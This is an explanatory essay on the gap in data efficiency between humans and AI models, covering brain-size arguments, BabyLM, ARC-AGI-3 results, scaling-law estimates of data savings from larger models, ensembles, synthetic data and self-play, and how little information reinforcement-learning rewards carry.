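The genome is too small for this to be literally true. It has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each comes to 750 megabytes, and only a fraction of that concerns the brain. A leading AI model takes up terabytes. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's synapses would take more than 10,000 times the genome's capacity. Patel concludes that people must learn the equivalent of a model's parameters within their own lifetimes.

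The genome could, however, hold a learning rule, a rough wiring plan and a set of drives. Patel cites Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, who argued that the most important thing evolution produced was the set of goals that steer a brain's learning. Curiosity is the best-supported example. In some Atari games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to do a long series of things right before scoring at all, and programs that learn only from the score make no progress. Agent57, which was rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations as well as for scoring, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual set. A simple drive can therefore make certain problems learnable, though this result doesn't show that Agent57 learned from as little play as a person would.

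Built-in assumptions can also be compact. One reader of the LessWrong essay cites a system whose designers hand-coded the assumption that the world consists of objects, physics, agents and goals. It then learned Atari-style games almost as data-efficiently as people. This suggests that a fairly short list of assumptions can replace a lot of practice, but the system was not a deep neural network, so it is unclear how to give a language model the same assumptions.

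Brains are also 15 to 20 times larger than models, if one synapse counts as one parameter. The LessWrong essay compares 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and Patel compares 100 trillion with about 5 trillion. Larger networks learn more from the same data, but Patel calculates from the Chinchilla formula that even an infinitely large one would reduce the data needed by only a factor of about ten. Equating a synapse with a parameter is little more than a convention. Reproducing the behaviour of a single neuron from the cortex in simulations has required an artificial network five to eight layers deep, which would make the brain effectively much larger. Byrnes replies that a full physical model of a transistor has 22 parameters, but a computer uses only whether the transistor is on or off.

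### An undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a learning algorithm that nobody has yet invented for computers. He guesses that this algorithm could train and run human-level AI on about one consumer gaming chip. He bases this mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain does, and treats data efficiency as supporting evidence. He grants that brains could in principle be enormous language models, but finds the differences too great. Brains keep learning throughout life, for example, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. Brains also seem to plan with a world model, an internal simulator of an action's consequences.

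His argument about driving avoids the unfairness in the usual comparison by giving the machine years of prior experience too. He imagines a general-purpose learning program that spends the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then gets 30 hours in a real car. He argues that no existing program would become a competent driver this way. If one could, he says, companies would have used it, because that would be much easier than what they do now.

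The LessWrong essayist partly agrees. He accepts that some algorithmic ideas are missing but expects them to look familiar, and he attributes part of the difficulty to the car's small computer. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, an existing game-playing algorithm, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of nonstop driving is about 17,500 hours, which is less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life but nearly 900 times the teenager's practice at the wheel. Neither he nor Byrnes can point to anyone who has run such an experiment.

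A better rule for adjusting connections seems less likely to explain the gap. The brain almost certainly doesn't use backpropagation, the method used to work out how to change each parameter in a neural network. But the alternatives that neuroscientists have proposed do no better than backpropagation on large models, and developers still widely use an optimizer called Adam after more than a decade of attempts to beat it. This evidence covers only the rules people have tried, and the brain's rule remains unknown.

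In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), psychologists at the University of Oxford gave people and transformers the same task. The 530 people and a set of transformer networks learned to respond to a query in a sequence according to a rule. The researchers varied how diverse the training examples were and how often examples repeated, then tested whether each learner could apply the rule to new queries and whether it could recall particular training examples.

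People and transformers responded to the mix of examples in very similar ways. Diverse examples helped them generalize, repeated examples helped them remember, and a balanced mix let them do both. People also did better when the more diverse examples came early, but transformers did not. On this task, at least, people and transformers don't seem to learn in entirely different ways, though they could still differ greatly in how many examples they need. Other researchers have tried to make language models benefit from the order of examples as people do.

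### Training on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, about what a child hears by age 13. A stricter track allows 10 million. Entrants may use any design or training method, and the organizers score every model on a test they keep secret until the end. The competition is therefore a way to test how much of the gap comes from training methods designed for plentiful text.

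The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes the 2023 and 2024 rounds. GPT-BERT, which won both tracks in 2024, combined two training methods. GPT-type models learn by predicting the next word, while BERT-type models learn by filling in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. GPT-BERT did both, so it could learn from each sentence in two ways. One of the winning entries in 2023 created additional training examples by recombining sentences from the permitted text, though a similar attempt the following year had less success.

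Many teams tried a curriculum that started with short, simple sentences and moved on to harder ones. It generally didn't help, as the Oxford experiment would suggest. The exception was a curriculum from Suchir Salhan and collaborators at Cambridge, which improved results in several languages. It kept the same texts but changed which words the model had to fill in, starting with nouns and verbs and moving on to determiners, conjunctions and adjectives, following theories of how children acquire language.

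In 2024 the organizers added a track with pictures as well as text, and no team in that track beat the organizers' own baseline models. If seeing the world is what makes children quick to learn words, no team found a way to give a small model the same benefit. But captioned pictures capture little of what a child experiences, so the result is weak evidence about how much seeing helps children.

A winning BabyLM entry only has to beat other models trained within the same word limit, not use language as well as a thirteen-year-old does. BabyLM has shown that changing the training task helps models learn more from the same words, but not that the remaining gap with people is small.

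### The cost of one more skill

All of these explanations concern how much data it takes to train a model from scratch. But Patel objects that a pretrained model still learns slowly. An educated programmer can learn another programming language without the many experts that AI developers hire to teach a model one skill. A student tries a textbook problem once or twice, while Patel says a model in training attempts each task hundreds to thousands of times. The DeepSeek-R1 and K2 runs, however, used far fewer attempts per task at a time.

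The gap exists partly because models are slow to store facts in their parameters, but also because they lack background knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, holds that reasoning models can automate a field only if their pretraining covered it well and the field offers an exact test of correctness. The foundation says that people's reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by what they know about a field. That contrast may be too sharp, since people in Dubey's study explored almost at random when the graphics were unfamiliar. Developers have also had little reason to use data efficiently where they can easily buy more.

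In-context learning is much faster. According to the LessWrong essay, leading models often pick up a new notation from one example, and can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. These are fairly easy cases, since a new interface usually resembles old ones. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation designed to be harder, is currently the most direct comparison of how people and models learn something unfamiliar.

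ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or recognizable pictures. They assume only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, so people can't draw on what they know about everyday objects such as ladders and door keys. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. To make sure that luck isn't enough, the designers required that programs pressing buttons at random for a million steps fail to beat any level after the first.

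The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on action efficiency, which is how many moves a player needs the first time they play a game, relative to a human baseline. Only moves that affect the game count, so the score measures data efficiency without penalizing a model for reasoning longer between moves. The baseline comes from real players, not all of whom succeed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one game, six of ten people finished all seven levels and one finished none.

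In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* traced the failures of two of them move by move. The models often correctly identified what a button did but failed to turn this into a general rule, or mistook the game for one from their training data. Sometimes they beat a level without understanding it, so they had nothing to apply to the next.

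Scores then rose very quickly. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative setup keeps the model's earlier reasoning from move to move and condenses it when it grows too long.

| Model | Standard setup | With earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
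| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the model used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The model wrote the rules of each game as compact logical statements, in a shorthand it invented, and used them to plan. Faisal (2026) gives the most recent scores in *ARC Prize 2026*, an article on the foundation's December results. On this kind of problem, in-context learning has closed the gap in the number of trials, but GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 in computing, while ARC Prize estimates that a human player's brain uses well under a cent of electricity per game.

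The two columns differ so much because a model that learns in context can use only what is still in its context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model had got past the first level of one game under the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its earlier reasoning was preserved. A person who has worked out a rule normally remembers it from one move to the next.

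The games may also have become more familiar to models. ARC Prize published the format in March, and a developer could generate thousands of similar puzzles and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the test. It notes that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used their numbering of colours although the prompt never mentioned it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a check on Claude Opus 5 with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. This doesn't prove that Anthropic trained on similar puzzles, and Ning's result concerns only Opus 5. But if Anthropic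 did, the model's few moves in a new game build on a great deal of earlier practice, as a teenager's few driving lessons do.

ARC-AGI-3 also suits a learner that works by writing down rules because, as ARC Prize notes, its games have fixed goals and the same action always has the same effect. Physical skills are harder to put into notes. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. They had five practice runs at each task, after which they could save instructions for themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100 and played a toy piano perfectly. But none of the nine got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes, mostly because they couldn't grasp things. Patel estimates that a person can learn to operate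 almost any robot arm by remote control within hours. Some of the models' difficulty may lie in the controls, however. When researchers at Robocurve gave Astra better software for moving a pair of real arms, without changing the model, it stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five in ten.

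## How far can extra computation replace data?

The computation used in pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%, as Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. A developer with computation to spare can save data by building a larger model, training it many times on the same text, combining several models, or generating more text to train on. Most of the savings measured so far are between twofold and twentyfold. These are valuable to a developer, but small given that models learn from tens of thousands of times as many words as people do.

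### An infinitely large model

The Chinchilla law gives a first estimate of how much increasing model size alone can reduce the data needed. For an infinitely large model, the model-size term (A/N^α) is zero, so the model can reach the same loss with a larger data term (B/D^β), and therefore with less data.

The saving depends on how large the model-size term was to begin with. In a compute-optimal model, the developer has divided a fixed amount of computation between size and data in the best possible way. Computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less data. The extra size lowers the model-size term by α%, and the missing data raises the data term by β%. At the optimum, these two changes cancel out:

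α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The model-size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term. If D∞ is the amount of data with which an infinitely large model reaches the same loss, then:

B/D∞^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D∞ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

| Fit | α | β | Data saving, D/D∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
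| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |

The fits have different exponents but give similar savings, because a larger β raises the number in brackets and lowers the power outside them. For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gave a model-size term of 0.08 and a data term of 0.075. An infinitely large model would have a model-size term of zero, so its data term could grow to 0.155 without increasing the loss. It would therefore need about 200 billion tokens, where Chinchilla used 1.4 trillion. Patel's figure of about ten comes from the same reasoning.

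Many developers train small models for much longer than the optimum because small models are cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues put current practice at around 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the optimum. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens, the corrected formula gives a model-size term of 0.173 and a data term of only 0.031, so an infinitely large model could reach the same loss with about 90 billion tokens, roughly 175 times fewer. Most of that reduction doesn't require an enormous model. A model with 34 billion parameters would reach the same loss with 650 billion tokens, 25 times fewer than the 8-billion-parameter model used, and increasing its size to infinity would reduce the tokens needed only by a further factor of 7.

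These figures extrapolate far beyond the sizes of the models used to fit the formula. The formula also assumes that a larger model always does better, however little text it is trained on, and it covers only models trained on each token once. Methods that reuse text could save more data.

### Repeated passes and combined models

Kim and colleagues tested how low the loss can go when text is scarce but computation is not. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and first tried repeating the text and enlarging the model. After enough passes, the loss on new text began to rise because of overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training text that don't help it predict other text. With the usual training settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when the team chose the best number of passes for each.

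The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update and so discourages memorization. The best value for the largest model was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. With this change, larger models were always better, and the loss approached a limit of 3.43.

Ensembles lowered the limit further. To build an ensemble, a developer trains several models separately on the same text, from different random starting points and in different orders, and averages their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters together did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues point to a theory that a single model tends to learn one of several useful clues in the data, while separate models learn different ones. The best ensembles used models trained for longer, and with weaker weight decay, than is best for a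 single model.

| Method | Limit of the loss | Data saving at the limit | Data saving of the best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition and larger models, usual weight decay | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Stronger weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The savings are relative to the first method, which already repeats its text, so they aren't directly comparable with the savings from the Chinchilla formula. The figure of 5.17 comes from two extrapolations, first to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones. The figure of 3.75 is firmer because five models of 1.4 billion parameters achieved it.

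The team repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found savings of at least fivefold at the limit each time. The fitted curves for the three methods had nearly the same floor and nearly the same exponent, between 0.23 and 0.24, so better training mainly lowered the constant B in the scaling law. If this pattern holds, the saving will be the same at any scale. Applying it to the largest K2 model would be a long extrapolation, though, because that model was trained on over 9,000 times as much text as the largest of these experiments used.

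Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation as running one of its members. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had such an ensemble write text, then trained a single small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. A model trained in this way from a single teacher of its own size also did better than the teacher. The teacher had no information beyond the 200 million tokens, so ordinary training must have left some of their value unused. Singh and colleagues also found that ordinary training left value unused, in their case by letting models look up passages from their own training data.

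The largest saving came in a different setting, where Kim and colleagues further trained Llama 3.2 3B, an already pretrained model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text from a collection of 73 billion. This is closer to the situation of a laboratory that wants to teach a general model a specialist field.

| Training on mathematical text | Average score on three mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
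| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes | 35.8% |
| 4 billion tokens, ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

The team reports this as a 17.5-fold saving, but part of that comes from a weak baseline. The run on 73 billion tokens kept the original settings, and the second and third rows show that these were far from the best, at least on the smaller amount of text.

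### The Slowrun record

Slowrun is a public challenge from the research lab Q Labs. Entrants train models on 100 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation or time, and aim for the lowest loss on new text. That is about 75 million words, somewhat less than a child hears by age 13. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency from an ensemble of models with 18 billion parameters in total. By June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) had reported a 12.9-fold gain.

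An ordinary ensemble is wasteful because every member is trained from scratch. Mandal and colleagues instead take many members from a single training run, which they divide into cycles of two passes through the text. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, starts high and falls during each cycle. At the end of the cycle, the program saves a copy of the model as a member of the ensemble, then raises the learning rate again, which pushes the model towards a different solution.

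Each new copy also learns to imitate the previous copy's predictions. This helps because the text shows only which token came next, while a model's predictions also indicate which other tokens were plausible. Finally, the program sets each copy's weight using a small piece of text that none of the copies has trained on. It often gives more weight to copies that are mediocre on their own but correct the others' mistakes.

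The record run made 960 passes through the text and saved 480 copies of the model. It trained on 96 billion tokens in total to replace roughly 1.2 billion tokens of new text. Returns were already diminishing, since 256 passes had reached about a twelvefold saving in data. Using the ensemble also takes a lot of computation because every copy has to run for each prediction, though Mandal and colleagues found that far fewer copies gave most of the benefit.

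The multiplier depends on the baseline. Q Labs uses ordinary small models, trained on between 100 million and 2 billion tokens, to estimate how much text they would need to match an entry's loss. The record entry had a loss of 2.987, which corresponds to 1.29 billion tokens and a multiplier of 12.9. But the reference models are weak when text is scarce. On 100 million tokens their best loss was 4.73, while Q Labs' own design reached 3.80 in a single ordinary pass and 3.37 in four passes. Those two results already give multipliers of about 2.3 and 4, so a good part of the 12.9 comes from a better design and a few repeated passes, before any use of ensembles.

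Mandal and colleagues also report a 16-fold saving on three benchmarks of science questions and physical common sense, where the entry's average score was 66.0%. In this range, one percentage point of accuracy corresponds to about 400 million tokens, which changes the multiplier by 4. The standard error on each benchmark is slightly over one point, so a 16-fold saving isn't clearly different from a 12.9-fold one.

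It is also debatable whether 960 passes through the same text should count as data efficiency. Byrnes thinks they should when a developer has plenty of computation and a fixed amount of data, but not when the aim is to compare models with people. Someone who replays a memory or plays chess in her head takes in little that is new, so she uses up time in which she could have gathered new experience, whereas a model's extra passes just add to its training. By this standard, methods like these help with the practical shortage of data without bringing models much closer to how people learn.

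### What a repeated or rewritten token is worth

The savings so far come from models that are very large for the amount of text they have. Slowrun's models have 18 parameters for every token, while developers normally use many tokens for every parameter. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes through a text are nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and that after about 40 passes further repetition adds little. Qin and colleagues investigated whether such a rule holds at every scale. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on new text, on repeated text and on paraphrases, and extended the Chinchilla law to cover all three:

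L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

Here D is the number of new tokens, D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η is the value of one of those compared with a new one. If η is 1, a repeated token is as good as new, and if it is 0, it is worthless. The value falls as the repeated text piles up:

η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*)), where r = D′/D

For the first few repetitions, η is close to 1. With endless repetition, the total contribution ηD′ approaches R* × D, so the corpus can never be worth more than (1 + R*) times its size. Muennighoff and colleagues treated R* as a constant, but Qin and colleagues found that it shrinks as the model grows and as the amount of text per parameter increases. For repetition, R* falls by a factor of about 2.6 with each tenfold increase in model size if the amount of text per parameter stays the same.

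The table applies their fitted constants to models with 20 tokens per parameter. The last two rows lie far outside the range they tested.

| Parameters | New tokens | Most the corpus can be worth with repetition | With paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 9 times its size | 8 times |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 5 times | 1.7 times |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.5 times | Barely more than its size |
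| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.6 times | No more than its size |

If the law holds at that scale, endless repetition would have made Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens worth at most about 2.2 trillion. This is much less encouraging than the constant saving Kim and colleagues predict, but the two results measure different things. Kim and colleagues compare a better training method with a worse one, with repeated text in both and no limit on model size. Qin and colleagues measure how much repetition helps a single model of a given size. They didn't test ensembles, so a larger saving may still be possible at large scale.

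The exact numbers are also open to doubt. When the team fitted the law to its two smallest model sizes and predicted the loss of the larger ones, the typical error was about 8%. That is a large error, given that Chinchilla was clearly better than Gopher with a loss only about 1% lower. The law also assumes that more repetition never does harm, but Kim and colleagues found that it can. Finally, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters wrote all the paraphrases, and a stronger model might write ones that remain useful to larger models.

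### Learning from related documents

Paraphrasing treats each document separately. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to use the connections between documents, such as that between a research paper and a program that implements it. They search the corpus for pairs of related documents and train a model to write the second when given the first. That model then writes new documents based on the whole corpus, and they train a final model on both the real and the synthetic text. The synthetic text can't bring in knowledge from a stronger model, because the model that writes it has learned only from the same corpus.

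In the smaller of two experiments, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, with only 10 billion tokens of real text available. When the real text was repeated 20 times, the model averaged 47.7% on six question-answering benchmarks. Replacing some of the repetition with 75 billion synthetic tokens raised the average by 2.3 percentage points. Using 200 billion tokens of real text would have raised it by 5.5 points, so the synthetic text provided 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text.

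With 50 billion real tokens and a budget of a trillion, the share was 48%. But Yang and colleagues had only 482 billion tokens of real text for that comparison, about ten times as much as the restricted model. And when they tested directly how well the model predicts new web text, synthetic text improved it only about a sixth as much as real text did. The method's advantage at large scale is therefore less certain than the average score suggests.

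Some of the gains were on trivia questions, which test factual recall. The synthetic text added no new sources, so it probably helped the model store facts that were already in the corpus. This fits the earlier finding that models learn a fact more flexibly when they see it in varied wording.

However, an automatic check found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. In one real review of San Diego coffee houses, the writer complained that the staff at Café Lestat couldn't make excellent espresso. A synthetic document based on that review described the same café's baristas as amazing and added a count of the city's coffee shops that wasn't in the source excerpt. A model that trains on both documents may learn a lot about how people write restaurant reviews without learning which café makes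 better coffee.

### Data with no facts in it

Other researchers train models on data that doesn't describe the world. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) use grids of cells in which a small neural network updates each cell according to its neighbours. To predict how a grid will change, a model has to work out the rule behind it. The team trained models on 164 million tokens of such grids before training them on ordinary text. This improved their language modelling by up to 6% and made them learn up to 1.6 times faster. It also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of good natural text.

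Grids can teach a model something about English, probably because both require the model to find a pattern in what it has just read and continue it. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) takes this idea further by drawing every training sequence from a new, randomly generated language. Memorizing any one language doesn't help, so the model can improve only by getting better at inferring a language from the tokens so far. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) compares several kinds of starting material in the same way, including artificial grammars, piano music and protein sequences.

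In these experiments, people choose what kind of data to generate. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) leaves that choice to a second model. The team, mostly from Tel Aviv University and Stanford, starts with two untrained transformers. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language that can in principle express any computation, and the learner practises predicting their output.

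The hard part is deciding which programs to reward. Cowsik and colleagues compare the update that a program's output would make to the learner's parameters with how those parameters have moved over the latter half of training so far. Output the learner has mastered causes almost no update, and random output pushes the parameters in no consistent direction, so neither receives much reward. The generator does best with patterns that build on what the learner has recently learned. Rewarding output for being hard to predict would fail, because a program can always add random bytes.

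The generator found programs for geometric sequences by round 256 and for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512. None of the 164 million programs the team drew at random produced either sequence. The learner also showed some in-context learning. When its prompt contained examples of adding two numbers, it first copied earlier numbers. It got the lower half of the binary digits right after about four examples, and the upper half as well after eight.

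Without any training on real data, the learner also became steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music as computation grew. The improvement followed power laws, with exponents similar to those for models that train on real data. Progress was much slower with purely random programs. Training on artificial grammars worked better for text and code but worse for images and sound.

Cowsik and colleagues explain this by splitting the data term of the Chinchilla law in two:

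L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

D_u is the amount of universal structure a model has trained on, such as copying, repetition and nesting, which occur in many kinds of data. D_c is the amount of contingent information, or facts about a particular world, such as who wrote a certain book. Computation can increase D_u without limit, but self-play doesn't change D_c. The loss therefore falls towards a higher floor than it would with real data, so a similar exponent doesn't mean a similar level of skill.

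The proposed formula fits the results, but nobody has yet measured the two quantities separately. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear how much this kind of practice would help a large model that has already learned such patterns from trillions of tokens of real text. Cowsik and colleagues regard it as a possible supplement to real data.

### What generated data cannot supply

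The distinction between structure and facts helps explain why these methods work and what limits them. Cellular automata and self-play add structure. Repetition, ensembles, distillation and synthetic documents mainly help a model make better use of the facts in its corpus. A model can't learn from any of these methods whether a new compound damages liver cells if the corpus doesn't contain the answer or enough evidence to infer it. In Forethought's terms, extra computation can ease a shortage of quantity, and sometimes of quality, but not of coverage.

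Some new facts follow from rules that a computer already has. A program can play out a chess position, run a piece of code or check a proof, and the result is reliable new data even if no one has written it down before. For such problems, computation can replace data almost entirely. Simulated practice for agents works the same way as long as the simulator is accurate. But for most questions in biology, medicine or business, nobody knows the rules well enough to compute the answer, so someone has to run a trial.

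If extra computation during training lets a model learn more from each document, it may still help a laboratory with a few hundred past results choose a better next experiment. The mathematics experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that a pretrained model can gain a lot from such training, but it used 4 billion tokens, far more than most laboratories have on a single problem.

### Companies looking for larger savings

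The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* describes two new companies that hope to train models on far less data by changing how they learn. Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million and estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. It is considering new loss functions and may replace gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its loss. Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. He was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion in funding.

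The Decoder reports no results from either company. Q Labs has published its methods, code and measurements, but its largest reduction in data is about an eighth of Core Automation's target. It got that result on a very small corpus, using standard tools such as gradient descent and ensembles. A hundredfold reduction would also exceed the maximum the Chinchilla formula gives for an infinitely large model, unless the baseline is a small model trained on far more data than is compute-optimal.

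## How much does a model learn from each attempt?

A model working in a field with few records has to learn from trials. In RLVR, the model usually gets a single score for each trial, either right or wrong. How much it can learn from that score depends on the model's pass rate, the share of its rollouts that succeed.

### The information in a right-or-wrong score

Information theory measures how much an outcome tells an observer in bits. An outcome with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a surprising result carries more than an expected one. If a model's pass rate is p, the average information in one score is

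H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

At a pass rate of 0.001, a success carries about 10 bits but comes only once in a thousand attempts. Each failure carries about 0.0014 bits, because failure was almost certain. The average, H(p), is 0.011 bits per attempt. It peaks at one bit when the model succeeds half the time and falls again as the pass rate approaches 100%.

Learning is also limited in practice because a model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in 16 rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^16.

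| Pass rate | Most bits per attempt, on average | Groups of 16 with any success | Average attempts to the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Over 99.9% | 2 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% | 10 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 15% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 0.16% | 10,000 |

At a pass rate of 0.1%, a developer has to run about 63 groups of 16, or 1,000 rollouts, for each group the model can learn from. Learning is also noisy. A lone success among 16 rollouts has an advantage of +3.9, compared with +1.7 each when four succeed, so training strongly reinforces everything in that one rollout, including parts that had nothing to do with its success.

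A demonstration, unlike an attempt, gives a model more information when the task is harder for it. A model that sees the right answer receives log₂(1/p) bits, which at a pass rate of 0.1% is nearly 900 times what an attempt provides on average.

A model that starts with a pass rate near zero may also spend most of its training at low pass rates, where each attempt carries almost no information. If progress follows a power law, as it does in pretraining, going from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in 10,000 takes about as much computation as going from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

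### Bits per token

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord extends this argument by counting the tokens in each attempt. In pretraining, a model learns from each token in the corpus separately. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model that has learned some language can already predict much of what comes next, so each token gives it less new information. Ord estimates that a token carries about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

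In reinforcement learning, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a score that carries at most one bit of information. That is under 0.0001 bits per token, or about a 30,000th of the pretraining figure. For long tasks, such as software projects, Ord assumes about a million tokens per attempt, which lowers the fraction to about a 3-millionth. The most a model can learn per token can also fall during training. DeepSeek-R1's rollouts grew from about 500 to about 9,000 tokens over some 8,000 steps, which cut this maximum about 18-fold.

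To check the figure of 3 bits, Ord compares GPT-4's estimated trillion parameters with its estimated 10 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 3 bits of computer storage per token. But models retain less than their storage could hold. Allen-Zhu and Li found that they hold at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, which would be 0.2 bits per training token for GPT-4. Using 0.2 bits instead of 3 reduces the ratio for a 10,000-token rollout from 30,000 to 2,000, though the lower ratio compares what a model keeps from pretraining with the most it could receive from a score.

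Ord notes that these numbers are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. He adds that a verifier could give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. He also points out that much of what a model learns in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

Because reinforcement learning supplies so little information, he also expects it to make models very good at the tasks they practise without the broad, unplanned gains that came from pretraining. He compares this with DeepMind's game-playing programs, one of which was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses.

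### Why a few bits can be enough

DeepSeek-R1's training raised the model's score on a mathematics competition fivefold, much more than this accounting would suggest. Its 5.3 million rollouts carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, which is less than many phone photographs. By comparison, the largest K2 model could have received some 45 trillion bits in pretraining.

Some AI researchers object that counting bits ignores what the bits are about. A model that predicts text receives a lot of information, but most of it concerns the wording of particular sentences, whereas a score concerns only whether the model did the task. They point out that reinforcement learning often improves a pretrained model markedly within a few hundred updates, and sometimes within ten, while pretraining never improves a model that quickly. They add that training a model to imitate its own successful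 rollouts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it gives the model feedback on every token.

But they concede that a few bits can change a model only slightly. Reinforcement learning can perfect a skill the model almost has, but it couldn't teach a model English from scratch. Programs that learned Atari games from random parameters needed enormous amounts of play because they had only the score to learn from. Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns by predicting material that resembles the tasks it will later practise.

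Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model needs few updates, but it still needs a great many attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained their models for 200 steps, and each step used 16 attempts (rollouts) at each of 512 problems. The full run therefore took about 1.6 million attempts, and even ten steps would take about 82,000.

### Learning a number by guessing

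The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports a test of the information argument. A small neural network had to learn one secret number between 1 and N. In one version, the training program showed it the number. In another, the program told it only whether its guess was right.

| N | Attempts when shown the number | Attempts with a right-or-wrong score | Ratio found | Ratio the bits predict |
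|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 10 | 7 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 | 65 | 82 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 | 300 | 430 |

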